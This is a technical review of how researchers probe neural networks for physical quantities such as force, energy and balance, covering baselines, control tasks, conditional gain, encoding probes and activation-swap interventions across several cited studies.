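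Liu and colleagues trained networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each one received. With two positions, a linear probe decoded the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the orbit with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the shape. They conclude that a network with a short history computes forces, as Newton did, while one with a long history fits ellipses, as Kepler did.

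Linear probes don't always recover the force from a frozen network. Christou and colleagues fitted linear probes for acceleration, which is force divided by the planet's mass, to four transformers of similar size. On 100 held-out systems, the mean squared error was about 99% of the error from always predicting zero. These networks had trained on 100,000 orbits instead of 10 million and used a different coordinate system, so the result doesn't directly contradict the 0.91, but it suggests that the earlier finding depends on details of training. In a separate fine-tuning test, the stars were at least 99 times as heavy as any in the original training data, so poor force predictions there could come from unfamiliar orbits.

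Even the successful probes may have decoded distance instead of force. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so the strength of the pull per unit of planet mass is exactly one over the squared distance. Their score of 0.999 is good evidence that the short-history network computes this quantity, but the data can't show whether the network represents a force or only a function of distance.

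A linear probe might match the headline score of Internò and colleagues using plain distance, without any inverse-square law. If a planet's distance from its star is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, distance and inverse squared distance have a correlation of −0.91, and the probe can flip the sign to match the score. On rounder orbits the correlation is even stronger. The masses don't vary within a system, so they only scale the force, and a correlation computed within one system can't show whether the probe accounts for them. On the orbit of Uranus, for instance, the probe's correlation was about 0.8, but its average error was about 70%.

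The formulas that Internò and colleagues extracted from the probe are inconclusive. The best one contains the term 0.1/r², where r is the distance, plus a sine term that they treat as noise. Newton's law requires both masses to multiply the inverse-square term, but in this formula neither does. In the simplest formula they list, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance.

They list star mass as one of the parameters that a held-out set can shift, but report no score for distance alone. A better test would compare planets at the same distance from stars of different masses. Doubling the star's mass doubles the force, so a probe that reads only distance would predict the same force for both stars and be wrong for at least one.

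## Baselines and statistical adjustment

A researcher working with recorded video or a public dataset can't add stars of different masses or springs of different stiffness, but can still compare the probe's score with other scores on the same trajectories or adjust for the confound statistically. Each comparison rules out one explanation for a high score, but most of them rule out an explanation other than confounding.

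### What the standard baselines rule out

A probe on the raw input checks whether the target was readable before the network processed anything. For springs that all have the same mass and stiffness, a linear probe on the current position and velocity scores about zero for energy, because reversing both signs leaves the energy unchanged. If the probe also gets the squares of position and velocity, it scores 1.00. A layer that scores 1.00 does better than the first baseline but only as well as the second, so the network has computed the squares but added no information. The baseline should also cover the same time steps as the layer. At step 20 a transformer can use twenty positions, so comparing it with a probe on one position would be unfair.

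Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, found that a raw-input baseline was too weak. Linear probes on a video generator's layers could distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. Linear probes on the compressed video that the generator works from did no better than chance, which suggested that the generator had constructed the signal. On 360 test videos showing possible and impossible versions of the same scenes, linear probes on the compressed video picked the possible version 50% to 55% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78% when the baseline used the absolute size of the change between frames in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. The input therefore already contained the signal, in a form that a linear probe can't detect, but the generator's layers may still make it much easier to detect.

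Random weights can also expose a quantity, so an untrained baseline rules out the architecture as the explanation. The untrained network's design has to match the trained one's in detail. In pilot runs, Modgil found that some ways of normalizing each frame inside a network cut the R² for log energy to between 0.01 and 0.02, so an untrained network with different normalization would make a meaningless baseline. A gain of 0.20 is impossible when the untrained score is already 0.90, so Modgil also counted a gain that halved the unexplained variance, which here means reaching 0.95.

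Shuffled labels show what a probe can score by fitting noise. For continuous targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the labels ten times and reports how much of the average shuffled error the real probe removes:

error reduction = 1 − (error with real labels) / (average error with shuffled labels)

A layer that encodes only amplitude passes this test easily, just as it does when whole trajectories exchange energies.

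### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. The neural network's high score on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that the layer represents parts of speech.

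Low selectivity isn't always due to the probe, because a probe can memorize labels for words only if the layer encodes each word's identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on random labels. It was the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, but another test in the same paper gave the opposite result. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for larger units.

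For physical quantities, random labels are more useful if the researcher builds them around a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a language model's reasoning steps, where the confound is a step's position in the chain. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by reading position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so position predicts the labels as well as before, but nothing else in the activations predicts them.

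The same shuffle works for springs if several runs share each amplitude and the researcher exchanges energies only between runs of equal amplitude. Suppose stiffness and amplitude are independent and have equal spreads on a logarithmic scale, so that predicting log energy from amplitude alone gives a score of 0.80. A layer that encodes only log amplitude then scores 0.80 on both the real and the exchanged energies. A layer that encodes only log energy scores 1.00 on the real energies and 0.64 on the exchanged ones.

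### Training on invented dynamics

If a probe performs better on a trained network than on an untrained one, training helped, but this doesn't show that the physics in the training data was responsible. Training a network to predict any smoothly changing image might teach it enough about shapes and sizes for a probe to read a physical quantity.

To test this, Modgil kept the fluid's starting flows but invented a different law of motion. Each starting flow is a sum of waves. Under the invented law, each wave faded and shifted at a random rate, independently of the others, and energy was not conserved. Modgil trained the same kind of network on these sequences, then probed it on real flows. For most of Modgil's targets, it scored as well as a network trained on real flows, so the real law of motion can't be the reason for those scores.

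The invented flows changed more slowly from frame to frame, which made them easier to predict, so the two networks' tasks were not equally hard. Modgil also trained a network on single frames, with no information about time. It learned to produce matching activations for two randomly shifted, rotated and reflected copies of the same frame. If this network scores well, prediction isn't necessary for a good score, although this network also benefits from altered copies that the predicting network never gets.

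Belinkov describes a related control, training the network on data where the property never varies. For springs, that would mean training on runs of equal energy and probing on ordinary runs. In language models, probes could still detect the property, even though it was no use for the network's task.

Of these baselines, only the shuffle within equal amplitudes rules out amplitude as an explanation. If training on real springs teaches a network to encode amplitude and nothing else about energy, a probe on its layers can still score higher than the baselines that use the raw input, the untrained network, the ordinary shuffle and the invented dynamics.

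### Conditional gain

A more direct adjustment is to hand the probe the confound. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the confound alone and another on the confound and the activations together. The difference is what the layer adds:

conditional gain = R² (confound and activations) − R² (confound alone)

In the spring example above, amplitude alone gives a score of 0.80, so a layer can add at most 0.20. A combined score of 0.90 means the layer added 0.10, half of the possible gain.

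Subtracting the two separate scores would be simpler but can mislead. A layer that encodes only log stiffness scores 0.20 by itself, 0.60 lower than amplitude, but its conditional gain is the full 0.20 because it encodes exactly the information that amplitude lacks. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model RoBERTa. Separate scores suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. When they also gave the probe the word itself, they found that the part-of-speech information not available from the word's identity persists much deeper into the network.

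Small gains need care, because noise that barely affects the ordinary score can remove much of the gain. If a layer encodes log energy with enough noise to bring its own score down to 0.91, its gain over amplitude is only 0.13. A given gain also means more when little is left to explain. For probes with normally distributed errors, Ghorbani converts it to a quantity of information:

information added = ½ ln [(1 − R² of the confound) / (1 − R² of both)]

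Going from 0.80 to 0.85 adds 0.14 units, over five times as much as going from 0 to 0.05.

Even the full gain doesn't show that the layer encodes energy, because the stiffness layer produces the same gain. Adding stiffness to the confounds doesn't solve this problem. Stiffness and amplitude together determine log energy, so the layer can't improve the prediction.

### Subtracting what the confound predicts

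Another option is to predict energy from amplitude, subtract the prediction, and probe for the remainder. Some researchers also predict each activation from amplitude and subtract that prediction. The table compares these adjustments for the same springs, with every quantity on a logarithmic scale.

| Layer encodes | Ordinary R² | Gain over amplitude | R² for the remainder | R² for the remainder, activations adjusted too |
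|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Stiffness | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amplitude and stiffness, separately | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As with elapsed time in the damped spring, adjusting only the target gives the energy layer too low a score, and adjusting the activations as well corrects this. A score of 1.00 then applies only to the 20% of the variance that amplitude does not explain.

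That percentage can be tiny. Suppose the stiffness is fixed and amplitudes range evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. Energy is proportional to A², so nothing about energy remains once we know the amplitude. But a researcher who fits a straight line in A explains only 98.4% of the variance. The rest is the slight curve that the line misses:

remainder ∝ (A − 1)² − 1/12

A linear probe on a layer that encodes only A² scores 0.016 for this remainder. If the researcher also subtracts the best straight line from the activations, or if the layer also encodes plain amplitude, the probe scores 1.00. It would then look as if the layer encoded energy perfectly with amplitude held constant, when the probe is only predicting the 1.6% of the variance left over from fitting a straight line to a curve.

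Conditional gain has the same flaw, but here the gain would be 0.016, too small to mislead most people. Both methods can be fixed by letting the confound predict the target flexibly, for example by including its square. In this example, a quadratic fit leaves no remainder. The researcher should fit the adjustment on the training trajectories only, as Modgil did for elapsed time, and report how much variance it leaves.

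### When the confound is measured with error

A simulator provides the exact amplitude, but researchers have to measure it in recorded video. Suppose measurement error makes up 10% of the variance of the measured log amplitude, which is an error of about 11% per run if the true amplitudes span a factor of three. Predicting log energy from the measured amplitude then scores 0.72 instead of 0.80. Adding a layer that encodes only the exact amplitude raises the score to 0.80, a false gain of 0.08. If the researcher instead subtracts what the measured amplitude predicts from both the target and the activations, the same layer scores 0.29 on the remainder.

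The false gain shrinks with more accurate measurement, not with more trajectories. Averaging four independent measurements of each amplitude reduces it to about 0.02. Repeated measurements also let the researcher estimate the measurement error, calculate the gain expected from a layer that encodes only amplitude, and require the real layer to exceed it. A badly tuned probe on the confound has much the same effect as measurement error, because the activations can supply information the probe missed.

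The adjustment is an estimate, and its uncertainty can be larger than expected. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) probed language models for signs that they had trained on benchmark questions. Such a probe can also tell sets of questions apart by their wording, so Braun estimated how much wording contributed and subtracted it. Across splits of the data, this correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as scores did under shuffled labels. Allowing for this variation raised the p-value of the only result that had looked significant from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Earlier simulations had missed the problem because they used an exact measure of the differences in wording, but it appeared when Braun made that measure noisier. With springs, it is safest to refit the amplitude adjustment in every bootstrap sample and every shuffle.

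### Predicting activations from physical quantities

Conditional gain can't distinguish an energy layer from a stiffness layer, but a probe that runs in the opposite direction can. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predict the activations from several known features at once, using ridge regression. They then remove one feature, refit, and record how much the unexplained share of the activations' variance rises. They call this an encoding probe. For the same springs, with log energy and log amplitude as the features, it would give these results:

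| Layer encodes | Rise when energy is removed | Rise when amplitude is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | 0 | 0.20 |
| Energy | 0.20 | 0 |
| Stiffness | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A real layer encodes many things, and the encoding probe measures how much of the layer's variance each one accounts for. If a layer has 32 numbers with equal variance, and one encodes log energy while the rest encode unrelated quantities, an ordinary probe scores 1.00 for log energy. Removing energy from the encoding probe's features raises the unexplained share of variance by only 0.006 if amplitude remains.

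Shen and colleagues found that, in the speech network wav2vec 2.0, the property that probes decode most accurately isn't always the one that explains the most about the activations. In the best layer for each task, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet speech sounds explained more of the activations than speaker identity did. In a version trained to recognize speakers, the top layers varied almost entirely with the speaker, although an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from them. Grammar also explained some of the activations beyond what word embeddings explained, so the network's grammatical information isn't just a by-product of encoding words.

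Comparisons between features are less reliable, because a feature made of more numbers can explain more variance. When Shen and colleagues compressed their word embeddings from 100 numbers to 25, the embeddings' contribution fell to about 57% of its original value. The same problem would arise in comparing energy, a single number, with twenty past positions. The method also cannot handle features that determine each other exactly. If the features include log stiffness, log energy and log amplitude, removing any one of them makes no difference, because it can be computed from the other two.

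### A worked case: balance and jumps in generated motion

Ghorbani aimed to show that networks that generate human movement encode physics that their output doesn't yet show. The networks, MDM and MotionDiffuse, turn a short description into six seconds of motion. Both are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, estimating the finished motion at each step. Ghorbani recorded all eight layers while two versions of MDM generated 6,000 motions and MotionDiffuse generated 3,000. Each of the three models also generated 2,940 motions from prompts about jumping.

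The targets came from the joint positions in the finished motion. Balance is how far the centre of mass, adjusted for its velocity, lies inside or outside the feet's area of support. Flight means neither foot is touching the ground. The fall rate is the downward acceleration during a jump, which should be 9.81 m/s².

A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on the best layer of the 50-step MDM predicted the final balance with an R² of 0.838. Calculating balance from the network's current estimate gave 0.783, and a linear probe on the estimate gave 0.723. MDM computes the estimate from its layers and the noisy input, so the estimate can't contain information that both lack. The layer probe's higher score might mean only that the layers hold the same information in a form that suits a linear probe, not that they hold more information than the estimate.

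Ghorbani therefore measured the conditional gain, treating the estimate as the confound. Every probe could be linear or a small neural network, with settings chosen on prompts not used for training. The combined probe could also ignore the activations if they didn't help. Flight is a yes-or-no target, so its score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random flight frame above a random non-flight frame.

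| Target | Network | Estimate alone | Estimate and layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance (R²) | MDM, 50 steps | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.000 |
| Balance (R²) | MotionDiffuse | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.000 |
| Flight (AUC) | MDM, 50 steps | 0.976 | 0.972 | −0.004 |
| Fall rate (R²) | MDM, 50 steps | 0.351 | 0.428 | 0.077 |
| Fall rate (R²) | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.076 |
| Fall rate (R²) | MotionDiffuse | 0.365 | 0.390 | 0.025 |

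For balance and flight, adding a layer gained at most 0.01 in any of the networks.

A gain of zero could mean that the method can't detect gains, so Ghorbani ran a positive control. The control mixed the errors of the probe on the estimate with noise and added the result to the layer's activations along a random direction. With this much noise, a linear probe could use the planted signal to raise R² by only 0.005. For balance, the method detected the planted signal easily and reported a gain of 0.013.

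For flight, planting a signal four times as large hardly changed the AUC, which was already near its maximum. A stricter score, which compares only motions from the same prompt at the same frame, detected even the smallest planted signal. A probe can't do well on this score just by recognizing that the prompt calls for a jump. The real layer didn't improve this score either. Without the positive control, the unchanged AUC would have been poor evidence that the layer adds nothing about flight.

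The fall rate is the exception, which Ghorbani found only after redefining the target. The original target included every body in the air, but in at least three quarters of the relevant frames the body was hovering. A probe could therefore score well by distinguishing hovering from falling, without predicting how fast anything fell. Ghorbani then kept only the falling bodies and used the jumping prompts to get enough of them.

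In the 50-step MDM, the gain of 0.077 has a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.107. It was still 0.069 in frames where the estimate also showed the body in the air, so the layer wasn't just locating the jump. Giving the probes the text of the prompt didn't remove the gain. The gain had fallen to 0.043 by 40% of the way through the process and was below 0.02 by 60%. It has to disappear by the end because the estimate then becomes the finished motion.

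The evidence is weaker for the other networks. On the stricter score, the gain in the 1,000-step MDM was only 0.021. In MotionDiffuse, one of two repeat fits showed no gain. All these gains also depend on how well the probes read the estimate. Even the best fall-rate score in the table is far below the 0.81 to 0.91 that label noise would allow, so a better probe could perhaps eliminate the gain if used on the estimate, or increase it if used on the layers.

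The amount of training data can reverse a comparison like this. In a pilot with 64 prompts, calculating balance directly from the estimate beat the linear probe on the layer, by 0.832 to 0.814. The calculation has almost nothing to fit, while the probe has 512 weights. The probe overtook the calculation somewhere between 52 and 100 training prompts. Ghorbani therefore repeated the tuned comparison with different numbers of prompts. The gain for balance stayed near zero throughout, and the fall-rate gain in the 50-step MDM levelled off at about 100 prompts.

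## Evidence from oscillators and pendulums

Studies of springs and pendulums have mostly decoded quantities that are confounded with others in the studies' own data. These should be the easiest systems in which to identify what a probe is decoding, because researchers know the equation of motion and can simulate any run they need. Interventions, in which researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output, have been more informative than probe scores, though they also have problems.

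### Three methods that need the same two numbers

Kantamneni and colleagues studied how their small transformers compute the next position and velocity of a mass on a spring. They considered three textbook methods, each of which multiplies position and velocity by a 2 × 2 matrix built from the spring's angular frequency ω and the time step Δt. All three methods start from the matrix A, with rows (0, 1) and (−ω², 0), which converts position and velocity into their rates of change.

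| Method | Matrix it needs | Entries that vary between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep (combines several earlier steps) | AΔt | Δt, −ω²Δt |
| Taylor expansion (adds up powers of AΔt) | (AΔt)³, among others | −ω²Δt³, ω⁴Δt³ |
| Matrix exponential (exact for any time step) | e^(AΔt) | cos ωΔt, sin(ωΔt)/ω, −ω sin ωΔt |

None of these matrices is in the input or the output, so each is a reasonable target for a probe. But all three depend only on ω and Δt, so a layer that encodes one helps to predict the other two. In the best networks, linear probes decoded the multistep matrix with an R² of 0.66, the Taylor matrix with 0.67 and the matrix exponential with 0.84. A researcher who probed for only one method's matrix would probably have found it.

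The sampling determines how much the matrices overlap. Kantamneni and colleagues drew ω evenly between π/4 and 5π/4, and Δt evenly between zero and one full cycle of the spring. With those ranges, a linear probe on a layer that contained only the entries of the matrix exponential would score about 0.41 for the multistep matrix and 0.51 for the Taylor matrix, averaged over the varying entries. Both scores are well over half of what the real networks scored. Shorter time steps would increase the overlap, because sin(ωΔt)/ω nearly equals Δt when Δt is small.

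To choose between the methods, they added three tests. First, they checked across 25 networks whether a better encoding of the matrix went with better forecasts. Second, they ran the probe backwards, predicting the activations from the matrix, to measure how much of the activations' variance the matrix explained. Third, they replaced the activations at one place in the network with the backward probe's predictions and let the network finish its forecast. A good forecast then means that the matrix contained the information the later layers use from that place.

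| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² of a probe | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of encoding with forecast quality | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of activation variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

The matrix exponential has the best result in every row, but the overlap affects the first three rows, and doing better than a guess of the average is weak evidence. The size of the errors is more persuasive, because after replacement, forecasts built from the matrix exponential had errors about a tenth as large as those built from the other two.

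They also rebuilt the activations with a false time step and checked whether the network then made predictions as if the time step had really changed. They tried this on two networks, one of which they chose because the multistep and Taylor matrices explained its activations unusually well. The matrix exponential worked best in both networks.

Other probing studies could easily copy their last control. They generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, probed them for the other two matrices, and got scores close to those of the real networks. So the multistep and Taylor scores could be by-products of the matrix exponential, and there is little reason to think that the networks also use those methods.

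This is good evidence for the matrix exponential over two named rivals, but there are other ways to forecast a spring. For example, a network could multiply the current position by 2cos(ωΔt) and subtract the previous position to get the next one, for any time step. Since 2cos(ωΔt) is twice an entry of the matrix exponential, a network that used this rule would probably pass some of the same tests. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single attention head with no further layers can't represent rules like this. Attention weights are never negative and add up to one, so the head can only average earlier positions, while the rule has to subtract the previous position. Most of the networks that Kantamneni and colleagues trained had several layers, which could get around this limit.

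The result didn't hold for springs with friction. The best probe scores fell to 0.51, 0.25 and 0.54, and all three matrices together explained less than a quarter of the activations' variance. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the network may use some other method, or that decaying motion needs less precision. They also cut the time step to at most a thirteenth of a cycle, to keep the motion from dying out too soon. With steps that short, sin(ωΔt)/ω and Δt differ by at most 4%, so apart from the effect of friction the multistep matrix and the matrix exponential are nearly the same. Scores of 0.51 and 0.54 are about what one would expect when the two are so hard to distinguish in the data.

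### Energy in a language model

A language model trained mostly on text can forecast motion if its prompt lists past positions as numbers. In *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 the motion of three masses joined by springs and of three coupled pendulums, and looked for activations that correlate with energy. Their August 2026 revision used the 14-billion-parameter version.

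For the revision, they simulated 500 runs, drawing masses, spring stiffnesses and resting lengths from uniform distributions. They then compared 20 runs that the model forecast well with 20 that it forecast badly. Among the energy-related quantities, the Lagrangian had the strongest correlations. These correlations peaked in the middle layers, were weaker in the badly forecast runs, and grew as model size increased from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

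The paper doesn't give the ranges of the masses and stiffnesses, so it is hard to work out what else predicted energy in these runs. It is also unclear how the inputs were scaled. According to the supplement, the researchers rescaled each series separately so that its 99th percentile became 1 and its minimum about 0.23, which would remove the amplitude from the prompt and leave only the shape of the motion. But in a sample prompt in the supplement, all three positions stay between roughly 0.88 and 1.00 through at least one full swing, which doesn't fit the formula. The supplement also doesn't state the units of energy, so it is unclear whether the energies are those of the original motion or the rescaled one.

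Positions alone don't determine absolute energy, even with the amplitudes intact, so the correlation between energy and the activations across runs depends partly on how the researchers sampled the masses and spring constants.

Chance correlations are a particular problem for total energy, since 20 runs supply only 20 values of it. Song and colleagues compare their correlations with those for random numbers "at the same scale as E". This baseline is fair only if each run keeps one random number throughout, as it keeps one energy, and they don't say in the supplement whether it does. In the 2025 version, the baseline's correlations for the masses on springs fell steadily as the prompts grew from 64 to 1,024 steps. This would be expected if the researchers drew a new number at every step, because chance correlations would then weaken as steps were added. With one number per run, longer prompts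 would have made little difference.

Another check in the 2025 version is also weak. Song and colleagues reasoned that an activation that matched total energy only by coincidence wouldn't also follow its kinetic and potential parts. They found that among the activations most correlated with total energy, the correlations with the parts rose and fell with the correlation with the total. Some agreement is guaranteed whatever the activation encodes, because total energy is the sum of the two parts, so any activation's covariance with the total is the sum of its covariances with the parts. Random numbers aren't part of the energy, so this guarantee doesn't apply to correlations with them.

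The correlations with the Lagrangian are less likely to arise by chance, because the Lagrangian changes at every step, but they have a different confound. Within a run, the Lagrangian varies with kinetic and potential energy, so an activation that tracks how fast the masses move or how far the springs stretch will also correlate with it. The supplement rightly includes the third mass's position, velocity and their squares for comparison, but separate correlations can't show whether the Lagrangian adds anything to these quantities. Testing that would require the conditional gain.

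The difference between good and bad forecasts could also come from the runs. The 20 failures may well have had faster or more complicated motion, which would change the spread of the Lagrangian and its relationship with the other quantities.

The revision uses gradient attribution to test whether the correlated activations matter to the forecast. The model receives the true positions of the first two masses and predicts the position of the third. The researchers calculate how much the probability of the third position's digits would change if they slightly scaled up one activation just before the model writes them. They repeat this for all 5,120 activations in a layer, sort the activations by their correlation with the physical quantity, divide them into groups of up to 64, and fit a line relating each group's correlation to its attribution. A positive slope means that activations more correlated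 with the quantity also tend to matter more to the forecast.

A positive slope is weak evidence that the model uses energy. Any activation that carries the third mass's position will matter when the model predicts that position, and it will often correlate with potential energy, because potential energy depends on position. The main fit also excludes the 10% of groups with the highest attribution, on which the forecast depends most, although the supplement repeats the analysis with them included. The 2025 version tested energy more directly by deleting the 1% of features most correlated with it, and the forecasts got worse. It does not report the effect of deleting the same number of other active features, so the damage may not have been specific to energy.

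The study establishes that some activations in Qwen3's middle layers vary with energy-related functions of the motion, but it does not separate energy from position, speed or the sampled masses.

### Swapping energy between pendulum states

Liao and Cao tested use more directly. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's angle and angular velocity a fraction of a second ahead, given the current angle and angular velocity. A linear probe then recovered the energy from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. Their swap test works like this:

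1. Treat the probe's weights as a direction in the space of activations.
2. Record the activations for two pendulum states, a target and a donor.
3. Replace the target's component along the energy direction with the donor's, leaving the rest alone. If the target's component is 0.3 and the donor's is 1.1, this adds 0.8 along that direction.
4. Let the network finish its prediction and record how much the output changes.
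5. Repeat for many pairs, and correlate the change in output with the difference in energy between donor and target.

A correlation of 1 means that the output follows the donor's energy. The correlation for the next-state prediction was −0.01, about the same as for a random direction. Liao and Cao then trained a new readout on the same frozen activations to predict the pendulum's turning angle, the furthest it swings from the vertical. With the same swap, the correlation for this readout was 0.97. They conclude that the network represents energy without using it to predict the next state, and that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity.

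The pendulums all had the same mass and length, so Liao and Cao can use the turning angle as a stand-in for energy. This also means that several descriptions fit the quantity they decoded and swapped, and "peak speed" fits as well as "energy".

They repeated the test on other systems, with these results among others:

| System | Quantity | R² of probe | Effect on next state | Effect on new readout |
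|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Wave on a 32-point grid | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Kepler orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Kepler orbit | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Body attracted to a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The wave doesn't belong in a list of quantities that networks encode but ignore, because the network trained to predict the wave's next state barely encoded its energy. Elsewhere in the paper, Liao and Cao report an R² of only 0.13 for energy in that network. The 0.99 matches a different network, which they trained to output the energy. A swap along a direction that barely carries energy should have no effect, so the 0.00 is unsurprising. The wave's energy is a sum of squares of the network's inputs, and the network evidently didn't need to compute it to predict the next state.

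Two bodies attracting each other by an inverse-square force don't move chaotically, although Liao and Cao attribute the 0.80 to chaotic motion. The body attracted to a centre and the Kepler orbit follow the same inverse-square law, and angular momentum was equally decodable in both, but the effect on the new readout was 1.00 for the first and 0.35 for the second. The size of the effect must therefore depend on something other than the physics, such as the sampled orbits or the details of training.

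Some of the reported effect sizes are unreliable. For the momentum of two masses on a spring, the paper reports an effect of −1.02, but a correlation cannot be below −1. When Liao and Cao computed confidence intervals with a more conservative method, the effect for the pendulum fell from 0.97 to 0.17, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.28. The near-zero effect on the next state hardly changed, so that part of the result is more reliable.

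### Does the new readout supply the use?

An obvious objection is that only the new readout uses energy, and the original network never did. A readout trained to predict turning angle has to find energy, or something equivalent, in the activations. The probe already recovers energy almost perfectly from a linear combination of the activations, so the readout will very likely rely on much the same combination. Swapping along that combination then changes the readout's output more or less by construction.

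Liao and Cao reply that the activations, the direction and the swap are identical in both tests, so the difference must come from the objective. That is correct, but it supports the objection they are answering. Attaching a new readout creates a new computation, and how it behaves is not evidence about whether the original one used energy. The 0.97 is better seen as a positive control. It confirms that the swap is large enough to be detected, which makes the −0.01 more informative than it would be alone.

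Another experiment supports the broader claim that the objective matters. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, researchers froze networks that predict how objects move when a robot finger pushes them, and trained new prediction heads on top. On one network, a head trained to predict the network's internal code for a future frame had an error of 0.34 on the effect of a push, where 0 is perfect and 1 means predicting no effect. A head trained on the effect itself had an error of 0.19. Giving the first head the object's true mass, drag and stiffness barely helped, so its objective seems to have limited its accuracy more than any missing information did. Here too, the better result should be attributed to the second head, since the frozen network only supplied the information.

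Liao and Cao's strongest evidence that the distinction matters comes from a test on twelve networks trained on a task with a misleading shortcut. All twelve encoded the relevant quantity with an R² of 1.00. For each network, they subtracted the swap's effect on the original output from its effect on the new readout. The difference was about −0.13 in six networks, which got only 14% of cases right on unfamiliar data, and about 0.66 in the other six, which got every case right. Across the twelve networks, the difference correlated with accuracy at 0.97.

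That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the networks form two tight clusters, and any measure that separates the clusters gives a correlation near 1. The evidence therefore amounts to one comparison between two kinds of network. The paper also doesn't describe the task, the shortcut or how the two kinds came about. The result does usefully show that a perfect probe score can fail to distinguish networks that generalize from networks that don't, but it is much weaker support for using the swap to forecast failures in general.

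### Why a swap can mislead in either direction

When a swap leaves the prediction unchanged, the network may be ignoring energy, but there are at least three other possibilities.

One is that the swapped activations describe an impossible pendulum. Angle and angular velocity determine the energy, but after the swap the energy comes from one state and everything else from another, so there is no correct next state. A network that has angle and velocity available can reasonably keep using them, and Liao and Cao call next-state prediction the worst case for finding that a network depends on energy.

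The network may also hold several copies of the same information. Liao and Cao estimate that, in four of their systems, the rest of the network undid between 76% and 99.9% of a swap's effect within one step. They therefore treat their positive results as lower bounds. The null results are also weaker evidence, because overwriting one copy of a number has little effect if the network can use another.

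The third possibility is that the effects cancel. If a network used energy to set the pendulum's speed, raising the energy should make a pendulum swinging right move faster to the right, and one swinging left move faster to the left. The predicted angular velocity would go up in the first case and down in the second, so over many states its correlation with the added energy would be about zero. Liao and Cao measure the effect on a single output coordinate. If that coordinate is angular velocity, the test could return −0.01 even for a network that relies heavily on energy. The slope they compare with random directions has the same weakness. Computing the energy of the predicted state or the absolute size of the change would avoid this problem.

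A swap that does change the prediction is just as ambiguous if the direction is confounded. A probe for energy may put half its weight on amplitude, so the swap changes both, and the network might be using either one. A swap along the momentum direction can mislead in another way. Momentum is a sum of velocities that are part of the network's output, so the swap can change the output even if the network never uses momentum as a separate quantity. Liao and Cao set these cases aside for that reason.

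Matched pairs of springs can help show whether the direction carries only energy or also amplitude. If it carries only energy, two springs with equal energies and different amplitudes have the same component along it, so swapping that component between them has no effect. If it also carries amplitude, the swap changes the activations, and any shift in the forecast comes from something other than energy. The researcher can then swap between springs with equal amplitudes and different energies. Liao and Cao's pendulums can't provide such pairs, because every swing with a given energy has the same turning angle.

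Researchers can also test whether a network uses a quantity without intervening on its activations. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* compares how strongly the forecasts and the true outcomes depend on a hidden parameter such as drag. In one network, predicted glides got shorter with drag at 1.04 times the true rate, although a linear probe recovered drag far less well than a direct estimate from the input. In another, a probe recovered drag almost perfectly, but the network predicted longer glides when drag was higher. A probe score therefore doesn't establish whether a network uses drag correctly. Like probing, this test requires samples in which drag varies independently of everything else in the scene.

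### Correcting a network's energy

An intervention can also be judged by whether it improves the network's own forecasts. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained three copies of DreamerV3, a video-forecasting network, on 204 clips of a frictionless pendulum. Bao then searched the activations for a polynomial that stays constant within a clip and differs between clips. The search used no energy labels, but the quantity it found correlated with the true energy at 0.967 to 0.975.

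That number means little by itself, because the same search on six untrained copies of the network, with random weights, found quantities whose correlations with energy ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. A fixed pendulum has essentially one quantity that stays constant within a run and varies between runs, so a search for constancy will tend to find energy in any activations that retain angle and velocity. The more modest finding is that training made the result consistent across networks.

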